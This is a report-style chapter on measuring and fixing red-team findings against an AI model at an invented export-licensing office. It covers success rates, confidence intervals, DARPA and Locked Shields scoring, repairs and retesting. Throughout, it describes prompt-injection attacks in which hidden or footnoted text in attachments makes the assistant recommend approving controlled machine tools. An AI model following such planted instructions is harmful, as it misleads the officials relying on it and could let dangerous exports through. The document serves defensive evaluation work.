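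Automation doesn't always produce a better attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two older automated methods to AI agents, and Kurakin and colleagues cite it as evidence that optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger, newer models. Attacking agents can also get stuck on variations of one idea, which *AutoPI* (2026) tries to correct by searching for substantially different attacks. The office's red team can use agents to produce and test hundreds of versions of a product sheet, but the former licensing officer still has to judge which ones colleagues would believe.

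Agents are also getting better at breaking into ordinary computers, which makes the stolen-account route easier. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that a study with Stanford University found that purpose-built agents could outperform most human professionals in a real penetration test, at a fraction of the cost. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that cheaper models can now do many such tasks because users can afford to run them repeatedly. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21.

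In June 2026, a US official told the news agency AP that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. The test involved US intelligence agencies and was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. The official cautioned that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in that time.

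Senator Mark Warner had given a stronger account at a hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP, so the public can't tell which version is right. The official's more cautious version fits tests by the security company XBOW. According to CyberScoop, XBOW judged Mythos excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them.

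Both accounts are about ordinary computer systems, and neither mentions an AI system that helps officials make decisions. If Mythos attacked the licensing office's network, it might find a way into a clerk's account within hours. The Glasswing test did not cover whether Mythos could also write an application that both the assistant and a licensing officer would accept.

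## How the exercise is scored

By week 8 of the first quarterly exercise, the red team at the invented licensing office has a hidden instruction that sometimes works. To measure how often, the testers put versions of it into 20 applications that an officer should refuse. The assistant's recommendation changes to approval in eight of them. Officers follow the recommendation in six, and the blue team correctly raises the alarm over five.

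The red team's leader could report that the attack succeeds against the assistant 40% of the time, and the head of licensing could report that officers refused 70% of the tampered applications. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the assistant's failures and the second measures the officers' decisions.

### Four things to measure

| Measure | Question | Result in the invented office |
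|---|---|---|
| Attack success | How often does the assistant produce what the attacker wants? | 8 of 20 |
| Decision effect | How many more bad applications do officers approve because of the attack? | 6 of 20 |
| Detection and recovery | How often does the blue team notice, and does it act in time? | 5 of 20 noticed, one bad licence stopped |
| Cost to the attacker | What does each success take? | Ten days of testers' work per bad licence |

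The attack success rate is the easiest measure to collect, since a program can compare the assistant's recommendations with and without the hidden instruction. The control team has to define success before the attack starts. If any drop in the risk score counted, the red team might claim success on 15 files instead of eight. The control team also has to define an attempt, because the rate per session can be several times the rate per attempt, as in Gray Swan's first competition. An office that looked only at this measure would overrate attacks that any officer would catch and underrate false company records, which can mislead an officer who checks the file by hand even when the assistant's recommendation is correct.

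To measure the decision effect, other officers read the same 20 applications without the hidden instruction. No officer should read both versions of a file. In the invented results, these officers refuse all 20, so the attack caused all six approvals. If they had approved two of the clean versions, the decision effect would have been four.

A low decision effect can also be falsely reassuring. Officers will rarely approve a tampered file if they refuse everything unusual or happen to have a quiet month. The same officers could accept recommendations like the eight that were flipped when they are short of time.

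The value of detection depends on which attacks the blue team notices. In the invented results, the blue team detects a quarter of the attacks but stops only one of the six bad licences. Two of its five alarms concern approved licences, one raised before the licence leaves the building and the other after the machines would have shipped. If all five alarms had concerned files that officers refused anyway, all six bad licences would have gone out unnoticed.

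The average time to detect is a poor summary because it leaves out every attack the blue team missed. Suppose one blue team catches five easy attacks in two days on average. Another catches the same five just as quickly, then finds five harder ones a fortnight later. The second team's average is worse even though it caught twice as many attacks. The office would learn more from the share of attacks that the blue team caught before the goods could leave.

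A blue team could catch all 20 attacks by flagging every application, but the 30 lawful applications in the office's fixed baseline would reveal the false alarms. If the blue team flags six lawful applications, that number should appear next to the detection rate.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in contests where teams attack and defend computers, measures defensive success by increasingly strict standards: the agent patched a flaw, patched it without breaking the service, or did both and also kept attackers out. For the licensing office, the strictest standard would be that no bad licence took effect and honest exporters still got their licences on time.

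Attacker cost can change which attack looks most worrying. *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?* (2025) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4.5 had a success rate of 34.4% at $235.29 per success, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had 15.6% at $0.88. Both models are old now, but an attacker with a small budget would still want to know both the success rate and the cost. Cost per success can also mislead, because the cheaper model may have solved only the easy challenges, and many easy successes are not equivalent to a hard one.

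Some attackers are limited more by other resources than by money, so their attacks should be scored in those resources. Country X has several million dollars, but it needs about a year to build each believable front company. If every refusal draws attention to a company, the office should count how many companies Country X would lose for each licence it gains. The scorekeeper also has to add the resources a real attacker would have needed to obtain any leg-ups given to the red team.

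### What 20 files can and can't show

Eight successes in 20 is a rate of 40%, but another 20 files would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, Wilson's formula works better than the simplest textbook method:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of files and z is 1.96. If the attack works on 8 of 20 files, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

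If the next quarter's red team succeeds with 4 of 20 comparable files after the repairs, the office shouldn't announce that it has halved the attack success rate. The repairs may well have worked, but the exercise hasn't shown it. The interval for 4 of 20 is about 8 to 42%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. Overlap alone doesn't settle the question, so the office should also test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, if the repairs had done nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time.

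With 20 files a quarter, the number of successes would have to fall from eight to one before chance became an unlikely explanation. The office needs about 80 files in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 40% and 20%. With 20 files, that chance is about 25%.

The assistant can read 80 files in an afternoon, but an officer who spends fifteen minutes on each would need 20 hours. The office could therefore run all 80 through the assistant and give officers a random 20, though it would then know the attack success rate much more precisely than the attacks' effect on officers' decisions. Running the same 20 files through the assistant four times can't replace running 80 different ones. Repeats are useful for measuring how consistently an attack in one document succeeds, but they don't show how the assistant would handle a different document.

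Reusing the same files in both quarters helps a little, because the office can compare each file's results across the two. If four files that beat the assistant in the first quarter fail in the second, and none changes the other way, that is like four coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens one time in eight. Six such changes, with none in the other direction, would be fairly convincing.

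Few testers seem to plan their sample sizes this way. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, written by members of Lockheed Martin's red team, reports that most cyber test teams continue until they run out of money or time. It proposes using test power (the chance of finding a problem that exists) and test coverage, both taken from classical statistics. An authority can do the basic calculation before it signs the contract. If the budget covers only 20 files, the authority should decide in advance to look for serious weaknesses and not to claim modest improvements.

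### How the number of tries changes the answer

An attack that works only 2% of the time will probably succeed at least once if the attacker can repeat it often enough. If each try is independent and has a probability p of working, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, that chance is about 18% after ten tries and 87% after a hundred. The report on an exercise should include the number of tries the red team had and, ideally, the chance of success after one, ten and a hundred tries.

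If the red team makes 60 independent tries and all of them fail, the attack's true success rate could still be nearly 5%, since an attack with that rate would fail 60 times in a row about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by n. To claim a rate below 1%, the office would need around 300 failures with no successes.

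Real tries are seldom independent. Sixty versions of one sentence may all fail for the same reason, which would make them closer to one try than to sixty. A red team that learns from each refusal may improve, so its hundredth try could be much more likely to succeed than its first. The formula is useful as a warning about repetition, but it predicts the outcome of any particular campaign poorly.

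It also assumes that nobody notices the failures. Suppose the blue team has a 25% chance of spotting each try, whether or not it works, and an alarm ends the whole campaign. Each try then has a 1.5% chance of succeeding unseen and a 25% chance of being caught. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of an undetected success before the first alarm is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.25), or about 6%. This estimate favors the defenders, because Country X could drop one front company and start again with another. Still, even a mediocre detection rate can greatly reduce the risk from an attacker who needs many attempts, though it helps less against one who has rehearsed in private and needs only one.

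### How the US Navy and Locked Shields score defenders

The US Defense Department's final cyber tests before a system enters service come in two parts, a cooperative search for weaknesses and then an adversarial assessment. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force explains its version in OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025). Testers evaluate whether the system can do four things:

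- prevent attacks by protecting its important functions
- mitigate attacks that get through, by detecting and responding to them
- recover to a known good condition, or at least well enough to finish the mission
- adapt as threats and weaknesses change

The handbook adds that the cyber division does not expect the fourth, adaptation, to affect how it runs a test. That makes sense for a single assessment, since adaptation takes time. A quarterly cycle could measure it, because each retest shows what the office learned from the previous quarter.

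After a Navy test, the data go to a scoring board and then through a series of reviews to judge whether the system can survive cyber threats and still do its job. If testers judge a system "Not Cyber Survivable" and nothing relevant has changed since, OPTEVFOR may not test it again, but the verdict still stands. The licensing office should copy this rule, or a manager could erase a bad result by skipping a quarter.

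Locked Shields, NATO's annual defence exercise, gives its blue teams points. In 2026, 16 multinational teams faced 8,000 attacks, according to Hack The Box (2026), a training company that supplied part of the exercise. Programs check whether each team's services are available, people playing ordinary users check that they work, and the red team scores stolen secrets and altered data. Slides from Tallinn University of Technology (2024) also list separate scores for reporting, legal questions, forensics and dealing with the media.

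*Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) sets out the simple formula that the availability score used to follow. Each service has a weight W, based on its importance, and an uptime U between 0 and 1. The team earns W × W^(U−1) points, which simplifies to W^U. At 90% uptime, a service worth 1,000 points earns about 500, and one worth ten points earns about eight. Ten per cent downtime therefore loses the team half the points for the important service and a fifth for the minor one. Pihelgas defends the harshness on the grounds that companies commonly expect working systems to be up 99.9% of the time.

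In 2021 the organisers switched to an S-shaped curve, as some of them explain in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022). They reasoned that users forgive a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and finally see no difference between a service that works 5% of the time and one that works 10%. They admit they don't know whether real users behave this way.

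The organisers' choice of weights is more useful to a licensing office than either curve. In 2022, teams could earn as much for keeping services running as for resisting attacks. Without points for availability, a team could protect its systems by switching them off. The organisers found that teams caused most of their own outages, since the red team saves attacks on availability for the final stages and earlier outages usually come from overprotective defenders. If the licensing office scored only blocked attacks, it would reward officers for refusing honest exporters, so it needs to give comparable weight to lawful applications that officers approve on time.

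The organisers also changed how they record human judgements. In earlier years, a report that earned 1,600 out of 3,200 points could outscore a better one that earned 350 out of 360. Evaluators now grade everything from 0 to 12, and the scoring system then multiplies each grade by the task's importance. This keeps a team's performance separate from how much the task mattered.

*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* compares three teams with nearly the same total score. Two kept their services running well but let in more attacks. The third kept attackers out but lost uptime, most likely because of its own defences. Nobody could tell from the totals that the third team would need quite different training from the other two.

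A points table suits Locked Shields, where many teams defend identical networks. The licensing office has one blue team and no others to rank it against, so the Navy's questions are a better fit. The office can borrow the separate grades and the equal weight for service without adding the grades into a total.

### DARPA's score for the red team

DARPA's SABER programme, which tests AI in military vehicles and drones, combines three quantities into one score:

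R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages ten kilometres an hour undisturbed and six under attack, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, which DARPA will rescale to between 0 and 1 once it has the baseline results. The three θs are weights that sum to one. Low values of P, T and C favour the attacker, and a higher R means a more effective red team.

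With weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, three invented results work out like this:

| Invented result | P | T | C | Weighted sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| Later, with a more damaging and quicker attack | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 2.67 |
| Later, with the same damage but less time and money | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 2.67 |

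DARPA wants R to rise above its baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. A rise from 2.00 to 2.67 is 33%, which meets the third target but not the fourth, which would require 2.8. The last two rows have the same R, although the vehicle is slower in only one of them, so a commander deciding whether to rely on the vehicle would also want to know which row applied.

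R is a score for the red team and doesn't measure the defence. DARPA told bidders that the score applies to the entire AI red team and that computing resources count towards it. A fall in R from one quarter to the next could mean that the defenders improved or that the red team lost its best member. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that the first exercise will also create baselines for the blue teams, but R can't be used as one.

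The formula has no term for stealth, even though DARPA plans to experiment with how noticeable its attacks are. An attack that every guard sees can therefore score as well as one nobody notices. A visible attack on a battlefield vehicle may succeed, but Country X fails if anyone reopens the file. If a licensing office used R, its score would not measure the condition its attacker cares about most.

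One row of DARPA's slides doesn't match DARPA's definition of P. For the drone, P should be the mission success rate under attack divided by the success rate without an attack, but the row uses the failure rate under attack as the numerator. Suppose a drone normally completes 80% of its missions and an attack cuts this to 40%. P is 0.5 by the definition but 60/80, or 0.75, by the row. If a stronger attack cuts success to 20%, P falls to 0.25 by the definition but rises to 1.0 by the row, so a more effective attack would lower the red team's score. The row is probably a mistake, since DARPA's written announcement defines P as a ratio of performance that stays between zero and one.

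The slides also call 1/R a stand-in for operational security risk, but it seems to fall when risk rises. In the worked example, the attack becomes more damaging and quicker, which presumably raises the risk, yet 1/R drops from 0.5 to 0.375. An authority that uses the formula should first try it on a few made-up attacks and check that each number rises or falls as expected.

### Severity ratings and single scores

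The weights in a combined score can decide which attack comes first. In the invented office, officers refused all 20 clean applications and 14 of the 20 tampered ones, so P for the hidden instruction is 0.7. The attack is quick and cheap. Suppose a false company history is slow and expensive but gets many more bad applications approved:

| Invented attack | P | T | C | R with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | R with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
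|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 1.69 |
| False company history | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 2.44 |

The hidden instruction scores higher with the first set of weights, while the false history scores higher with the second set, which suits a patient state with a large budget. The attacks are the same in both columns. DARPA says its weights reflect the operational setting and may differ between its two exercises. That is sensible, but it means a higher R in the second exercise won't necessarily indicate a better red team.

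An office that must have a combined score should fix the weights before the attack, when nobody knows whom they will favour. It should then calculate how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. If a small change reverses the order, the office should state in its report that the ranking is a matter of opinion.

Severity ratings raise similar problems with words instead of numbers. Testers often label each weakness low, medium, high or critical, but the labels depend on who applies them. A network specialist might call white text in a product sheet a medium problem because it doesn't open a way into the server. The former licensing officer would call it critical because it can release equipment for making missiles. The office can reduce such disagreements by defining the labels in terms of its decisions:

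| Rating | Meaning in the invented office |
|---|---|
| Critical | A bad licence that the office can't recall before the goods ship |
| High | A bad licence that it can still recall |
| Medium | A bad recommendation that officers reject |
| Low | Strange output that leaves the recommendation unchanged |

Two members of the control team should rate each weakness separately and record where they disagree. The control team does this because the red team has a reason to rate its own discoveries highly, and the system's owner has a reason to play them down. The rating should cover only the harm, and the cost and likelihood of the attack should go in separate columns. Otherwise, a "medium" could mean either a disaster that is hard to cause or a nuisance that is easy to cause, and these need different responses.

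The severity labels are ranks, so adding or averaging them makes no sense. Four low-rated weaknesses don't equal one critical weakness. An office that reports closing 18 of its 20 findings may have left open the two that would let a state obtain whatever it wants.

If a minister insists on one number, the office can report how many bad licences would have led to a shipment. In the first quarter this was five of 20, because officers approved six and the blue team stopped one of them. The number needs no weights and is easy to understand, but it has a confidence interval of about 11 to 47% and covers only the attack that the red team tried.

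### How teams play the score

People who know how they will be scored tend to focus on the score itself. In Locked Shields, some blue teams have set up dummy services that answer any request, so that the scoring program finds something running. Others have replaced a working website with static pages that look normal but no longer connect to a database. A team could also work out which network addresses belong to the scoring program and block all others, so that the service would get a perfect score even though no user could reach it.

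Pihelgas describes how the organisers make it harder for teams to fool the scoring program. The program changes its addresses at random every five to ten minutes, varies the time between checks and identifies itself as an ordinary web browser. To test an online shop, it logs in, fills a basket, pays and checks that the order has been saved. Human users catch some tricks that the program misses, and the organisers can deduct points from a team that fools it.

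ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, written for a cyber defence competition, includes a different safeguard. Part of each team's score depends on whether its defences would work in a real workplace, politically as well as technically. A team that disabled file uploads to stop an attack could lose marks on this part. The licensing office could ask an exporter's representative or an official who deals with complaints to judge the blue team's measures in the same way.

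Rankings can also tempt teams to keep useful knowledge from rivals. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2024 demonstrated the real power of cooperative defence* (2024) praises that year's teams for sharing information despite the competition. Such sharing can't be taken for granted, because teams care about their rank. When the organisers withheld the general ranking in 2021, most teams posted their totals in a chat to compare them. A ministry that published a league table of its licensing, visa and customs offices would give each office a reason not to tell the others about an attack they should know about.

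Participants in the invented office's exercise can cheat in several ways, mostly without realizing it. Officers can refuse anything unusual during exercise season. The vendor can block the exact wording of last quarter's instruction. A red team paid per finding can report one weakness as five, and a manager who wants good results for the year can pick an easy attack route. The scorekeeper can catch some of this by comparing records. For example, an alarm raised before anyone has opened the tampered file suggests that someone leaked the plan.

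The best protection against memorised answers is to pair each of the ten known attacks in the office's fixed baseline with a hidden variant. This is a new version with the same aim, which the repairers don't see before the test. If the original uses white type to hide an instruction to recommend approval, the variant might be a visible footnote with the claim that a specialist has already cleared the goods.

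The office then scores the two sets separately. Suppose that after the repairs it blocks all ten old attacks but only four of the ten variants. Even with such small numbers, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Most likely, the repairs were specific to the old attacks and left the underlying weakness in place.

That conclusion depends on the variants being no harder to stop than the originals. The control team should check this by testing both sets on the unrepaired copy of the assistant and keep only variants that succeed about as often as the attacks they are based on. Once the repairers have seen a variant, it can join the list of old attacks, and the control team has to write another.

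## Fixing what was found, and whether repeated exercises lower risk

By week 10 the invented licensing office knows that a hidden instruction in a product sheet can get machine tools approved for Country X. The vendor cannot fix this by correcting a few lines of code, as it could with an ordinary software bug, because the model processes the instruction and the product description in the same way, as text.

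### Why AI flaws are hard to patch

Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress in making the classifiers robust.

The vendor could retrain its model on the red team's attacks, as OpenAI did with attacks from GPT-Red, but the model might still fall for other kinds of attack. Retraining is even less reliable after data poisoning, because the model will relearn the same error from any false record the office has missed. Filters don't fully solve these problems either, because attackers can adapt to them, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

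Conventional computing also has a few flaws like this. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. Engineers can't remove either problem, so they block known attacks, make other attacks harder and put several layers of defence around the weak part.

Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also suggest recording an unpatchable flaw as a class and listing each working attack as a separate entry under it. In the licensing office, the class is "the assistant follows instructions in attachments", and instructions hidden in white type on a white page are one entry. Stripping out white type closes that entry but leaves the class open. If the report marks the entry "fixed" without saying that the class is still open, the head of licensing will think the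 office is safer than it is.

They are more hopeful about AI systems, which are not yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into its old protocol. A licensing office can still change what its assistant does.

### Repairs that don't need a better model

Suppose the first exercise produced five findings. Each has a repair that the office can make itself:

| Invented finding | Repair | What Country X could still try |
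|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows hidden text in a product sheet | Restrict what it reads to text that a person can see on the page | A visible footnote with the same instruction |
| A low risk score keeps an application away from the specialist | Cut its permissions, so that it can send cases to a specialist but never keep them away | Flooding the specialists with cases |
| A history of harmless orders makes the front company look reliable | Add a second source, such as a check by the embassy in the buyer's country | Renting real premises and hiring real staff |
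| Officers accept the draft recommendation within fifteen minutes | Change how officials use the output, so that they write down their own view of the goods before they see the score | An application that misleads a careful reader |
| An accurate but carefully worded specification lowers the score | Withdraw the score for machine tools | Waiting until the office brings it back |

The change to permissions is probably the most valuable, because it works however the attacker fools the model. If a fixed list of controlled goods decides which applications go to a specialist, a planted instruction can't stop the machine tools application from reaching one. If the office gets 20 such applications a week and each takes an hour to review, it needs about half of one specialist's time.

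A second source has to be independent of the first. Three trade directories that copy their entries from one company register count as one source, because an attacker who can write to the register can change the entries in all three.

Asking officers first for their own view adds perhaps two minutes to a case. It may also stop working after a month, once officers get used to typing "fine" in the box, so the office should read a sample of these notes next quarter.

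The office can withdraw only part of the system, removing the score for machine tools and keeping the assistant's summaries for everything else. Managers will resist any withdrawal if they think the only alternative is going back to fully manual work.

Several repairs together protect the office less than their separate results suggest. Suppose a text cleaner stops 80% of attacks and officers refuse 70% of the bad applications that remain. If the two repairs fail independently, only 6% get through. But a planted instruction may get past both the cleaner and the officer because it looks like a routine office note, so the office has to test the repairs together to know the real figure.

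### Triage, owners and deadlines

In the invented office, the control team and the blue team go through the findings in one meeting. For each finding, they take these steps:

1. Check whether the live assistant has the same weakness. If it does and the finding is critical, the office adds a stopgap that day or stops using that function.
2. Record both the class of weakness and the attack that revealed it.
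3. Name one owner, who must have the power to make the repair. "The IT department" is not an owner.
4. Set one date for the stopgap and another for the lasting repair.
5. Write down the test that will close the finding, and who will run it. The owner can't close it alone.

A critical finding needs a lasting repair by the end of week 12, or the affected function stays off. A high-rated finding needs a stopgap within a week and a lasting repair within the quarter. Medium-rated findings can wait for the next quarter, and the office can simply log low-rated ones and check whether they become more common.

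A US case shows how slow fixes can be without clear owners and dates. In early 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a SILENTSHIELD exercise, an unannounced attack on a large civilian federal organisation. Its red team got in through a web server that the organisation had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told its contacts in the organisation, who knew about the exercise. The organisation still took more than two weeks to install the patch, and it didn't investigate the affected servers thoroughly. During about the same two weeks, somebody publicly released code for exploiting the flaw.

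CISA also found that the organisation had split responsibility for individual security tools among several groups. The security team couldn't quickly change the detection rules on its own network because it had to go through those groups.

The Bank of England advises financial firms to measure repairs by how much they reduce risk, not only by whether technical tasks are finished. For the licensing office, finding that no hidden instruction changed a recommendation in 60 attempts would be closer to a measure of reduced risk than recording that the text cleaner was installed. The Bank also advises firms to involve internal auditors, check that fixes work in practice and look for underlying causes, since a quick fix can leave the original weakness in place. At the licensing office, an underlying cause might be a performance target that gives officers fifteen minutes for a case that needs thirty.

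Some findings will stay open. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, but somebody should make that choice openly. The person who accepts a risk should be the one who would answer for the harm, which in this case means the head of licensing and not the assistant's administrator. An invented acceptance note might read:

> Until 31 July, I accept that the assistant may follow instructions in the visible text of an attachment. The vendor has no fix yet. A specialist will read every application for controlled machine tools, whatever its score. If the red team gets a bad application past a specialist, I will withdraw all risk scores the same day.

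The note has an end date and a condition that would change the decision. If the head of licensing wants to renew it, the request should go to someone more senior, because a risk meant to be temporary can otherwise last for years.

### Telling the vendor and other users of the model

The vendor needs enough detail to repeat the attack: the planted text, the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. It doesn't need the intelligence report on Country X or the office's thresholds for referral. The office should also say which parts of the problem come from its own systems. For example, if the model flagged the instruction but the office's interface cut off the warning, the vendor has little to repair.

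People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually keep it quiet until the vendor has a patch. This works less well when a patch may never exist. Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable AI flaws to need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more people. Flaws in models that anyone can download are even harder to deal with, since the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

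The licensing office therefore shouldn't wait for the vendor before warning other authorities. A visa office that uses the same model to summarise applicants' letters probably has the same weakness. The first warning can be short, with the class of weakness, the model versions the office tested and a stopgap that works. The office can then send the exact attack text through a secure channel to colleagues who need it to test their own systems.

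Offices with connected systems need a warning even if they use a different model. In the SILENTSHIELD exercise, the red team used the organisation's links with its partners to break into one partner's systems. According to CISA, regular assessments rarely test such routes, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns which network.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing findings lets other organisations look for the same weaknesses and helps the public judge whether officials are fixing them. It can also show a hostile state where to attack. This danger lasts longer for AI than for most software because the weakness may still be there a year later.

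Existing programmes differ in which findings they publish and which they keep private. UK regulators once shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then announced the first full publication of the pooled findings. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) explains that the regulators wanted the whole sector to learn from the tests. The published findings include poor password storage at some firms but omit the firms' names.

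CISA publishes far more technical detail and leaves out the organisation's name. An early copy of its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), about an attack on an infrastructure operator, is marked for the recipient's organisation only, with a note that the final version will be public. The organisation's staff can therefore read the findings before outsiders do.

The Pentagon's test office, known as DOT&E, keeps detailed results classified and publishes summaries. For example, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that a new Navy jamming system isn't yet reliable enough for operational missions, but DOT&E's judgement of how well the system would survive a cyberattack is in a separate classified report.

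Pooling works poorly for a single licensing office, because everybody would know whose findings they were. The office could publish jointly with the visa and customs authorities instead. A sensible public version would include the general type of attack, the number of findings at each severity, and how many had passed a retest or missed their deadline. It would leave out working attack texts, scoring thresholds and open critical findings. Country X would gain far more from learning that the repair for machine tools isn't due until July than from learning that attachments can carry hidden instructions, which is already widely known.

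Secrecy also makes it easier for a manager to hide having ignored the findings, so someone outside the office, such as an auditor with security clearance or a parliamentary committee, should see them in full.

### How to retest a repair

The retest begins by repeating the original attack unchanged. If the attack still works, the office either failed to install the fix or chose the wrong one. If the attack fails, the office has learned fairly little, because the people who made the fix knew exactly what they had to stop.

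The SILENTSHIELD defenders had this problem with ordinary malicious software. After finding one of the red team's files, they wrote detection rules for the tool that had loaded it. The rules uncovered several similar files but missed all six of the other toolkits the team was using to control computers. CISA adds that the organisation was used to catching its own internal red team, which relied on particular methods. A new attacker using different methods evaded nearly all of the organisation's detections.

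The invented office therefore retests in four rounds:

- the old attack, word for word
- the same instruction in new words or in another part of the document
- a different way to the same result, such as a cover letter claiming that the office approved an identical order last year
- a free attempt by testers who know what the repair is and have two days to beat it

The last round is realistic because Country X could learn about the repair from a former employee or by trial and error. It also resembles the adaptive tests in which published defences failed more closely than the other rounds do.

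CSET suggests two ways to make the results easier to interpret. The first is to test a system with its defences switched off as well as on. If a new attack fails both times, the attack was weak, and its failure is not evidence that the repair works. The second is to count how many words or characters testers have to change before an attack works again. A repair that three new words can defeat has done almost nothing, but if the testers had to rewrite the whole document and needed both days, the repair has at least made the attack harder.

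The office also reruns its lawful applications, because a repair can cause harm of its own. With the usual caution about small samples, the combined results might mean the following:

| Old attack | New variants | Lawful applications | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Approved | The repair failed or is missing |
| Fails | Work | Approved | The repair fits one attack and leaves the class open |
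| Fails | Fail | Often refused | The office now refuses anything unusual |
| Fails | Fail | Approved | The repair works against the methods that the testers tried |

Only the last result should close a finding, and the finding should stay closed only until the model or the office's procedures change. People who wrote the original attack tend to write variants that resemble it, so the office should bring in at least one new tester for each retest. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to use a different testing company from one CBEST assessment to the next, and regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why.

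### Evidence from repeated cyber exercises

There is plenty of evidence that exercises find flaws. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in 13 CBEST assessments in 2025. In its attack on the infrastructure operator, CISA (2024) took over a server that controls logins across the network and reached a control screen for industrial equipment.

SILENTSHIELD also measured how long an intruder could stay. The red team worked for five months without the defenders noticing. It obtained the passwords for the organisation's entire Windows network, helped by a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. A bug in the team's software once sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. Security software caught several of the team's files, including one from the first phishing email, but staff did not always read the alerts. The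 organisation kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month it might have lost its records of the original break-in.

The red team then spent about three months working with the defenders. It withheld the names of its files and the addresses of the computers it had taken over, so the defenders had to learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. The organisation removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, and replaced most service-account passwords. It also rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and began to look for servers sending data out unexpectedly. CISA reports "measurable improvements" in response times but gives no measurements. It does not describe a second unannounced attack, which would have been the best test of the repairs.

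The US military has a longer record of repeated tests. In fiscal year 2003, Congress created DOT&E's programme of cyber assessments during major exercises. Two decades later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* claimed that military commands "almost always" do better in later assessments because each assessment ends with recommendations. Several commands had improved their outer defences and were detecting attacks faster, so they stopped more red teams from reaching their objectives. Red teams that got inside still generally succeeded.

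This is the best evidence here that repetition helps, but it has serious weaknesses. DOT&E is judging the effect of its own advice, and the reports on individual commands are classified. The red teams may also have become less capable, which would make the same defences look better. DOT&E reports that the teams had lost many of their experienced members over several years. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 attributes their limited ability to imitate state attackers to shortages of staff and resources.

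Real attackers also keep improving. Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, quotes DOT&E's conclusion for fiscal 2018 that networks had become harder to breach but were not improving faster than potential adversaries. MeriTalk, apparently covering the same report, reports 50 tests with commands and services and describes a gap between the red teams and the most advanced attackers. Five years later, DOT&E still expected a conflict with such an adversary to degrade critical missions. The commands may well have become better at stopping their own red teams without becoming safer from the attackers those teams were meant to imitate.

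The CBEST reports are harder to use as a record of progress because the firms taking part can differ from one year to the next. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) describes weak passwords, excessive access rights, unpatched systems, poorly divided networks and staff who fell for phishing. The 2025 findings include all of these again, but that doesn't show that any firm failed to make its repairs. Firms' day-to-day threat-intelligence work was among their weakest areas in 2024 and was the strongest for most firms in 2025. However, the 2025 scores were the firms' own assessments, and the change may reflect which firms took part.

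None of these reports compares real breaches at organisations that ran exercises with breaches at similar organisations that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious breaches are fairly rare, and organisations that pay for exercises probably spend more on security generally. Better detection could also raise the number of known breaches, since an organisation that doesn't notice an intruder for five months can't report the breach during that time.

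There is less evidence for AI systems. The competitions and automated attacks by Gray Swan, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others count successful attacks in tests. They do not measure whether exercises led to fewer real attacks or wrong decisions at public authorities. A study that does may exist, but for now the claim that repeated AI exercises reduce breaches rests on an analogy with cyber security, where exercises have not been proven to reduce breaches either. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was still preparing to assess military AI, with tabletop exercises and plans for a permanent test range.

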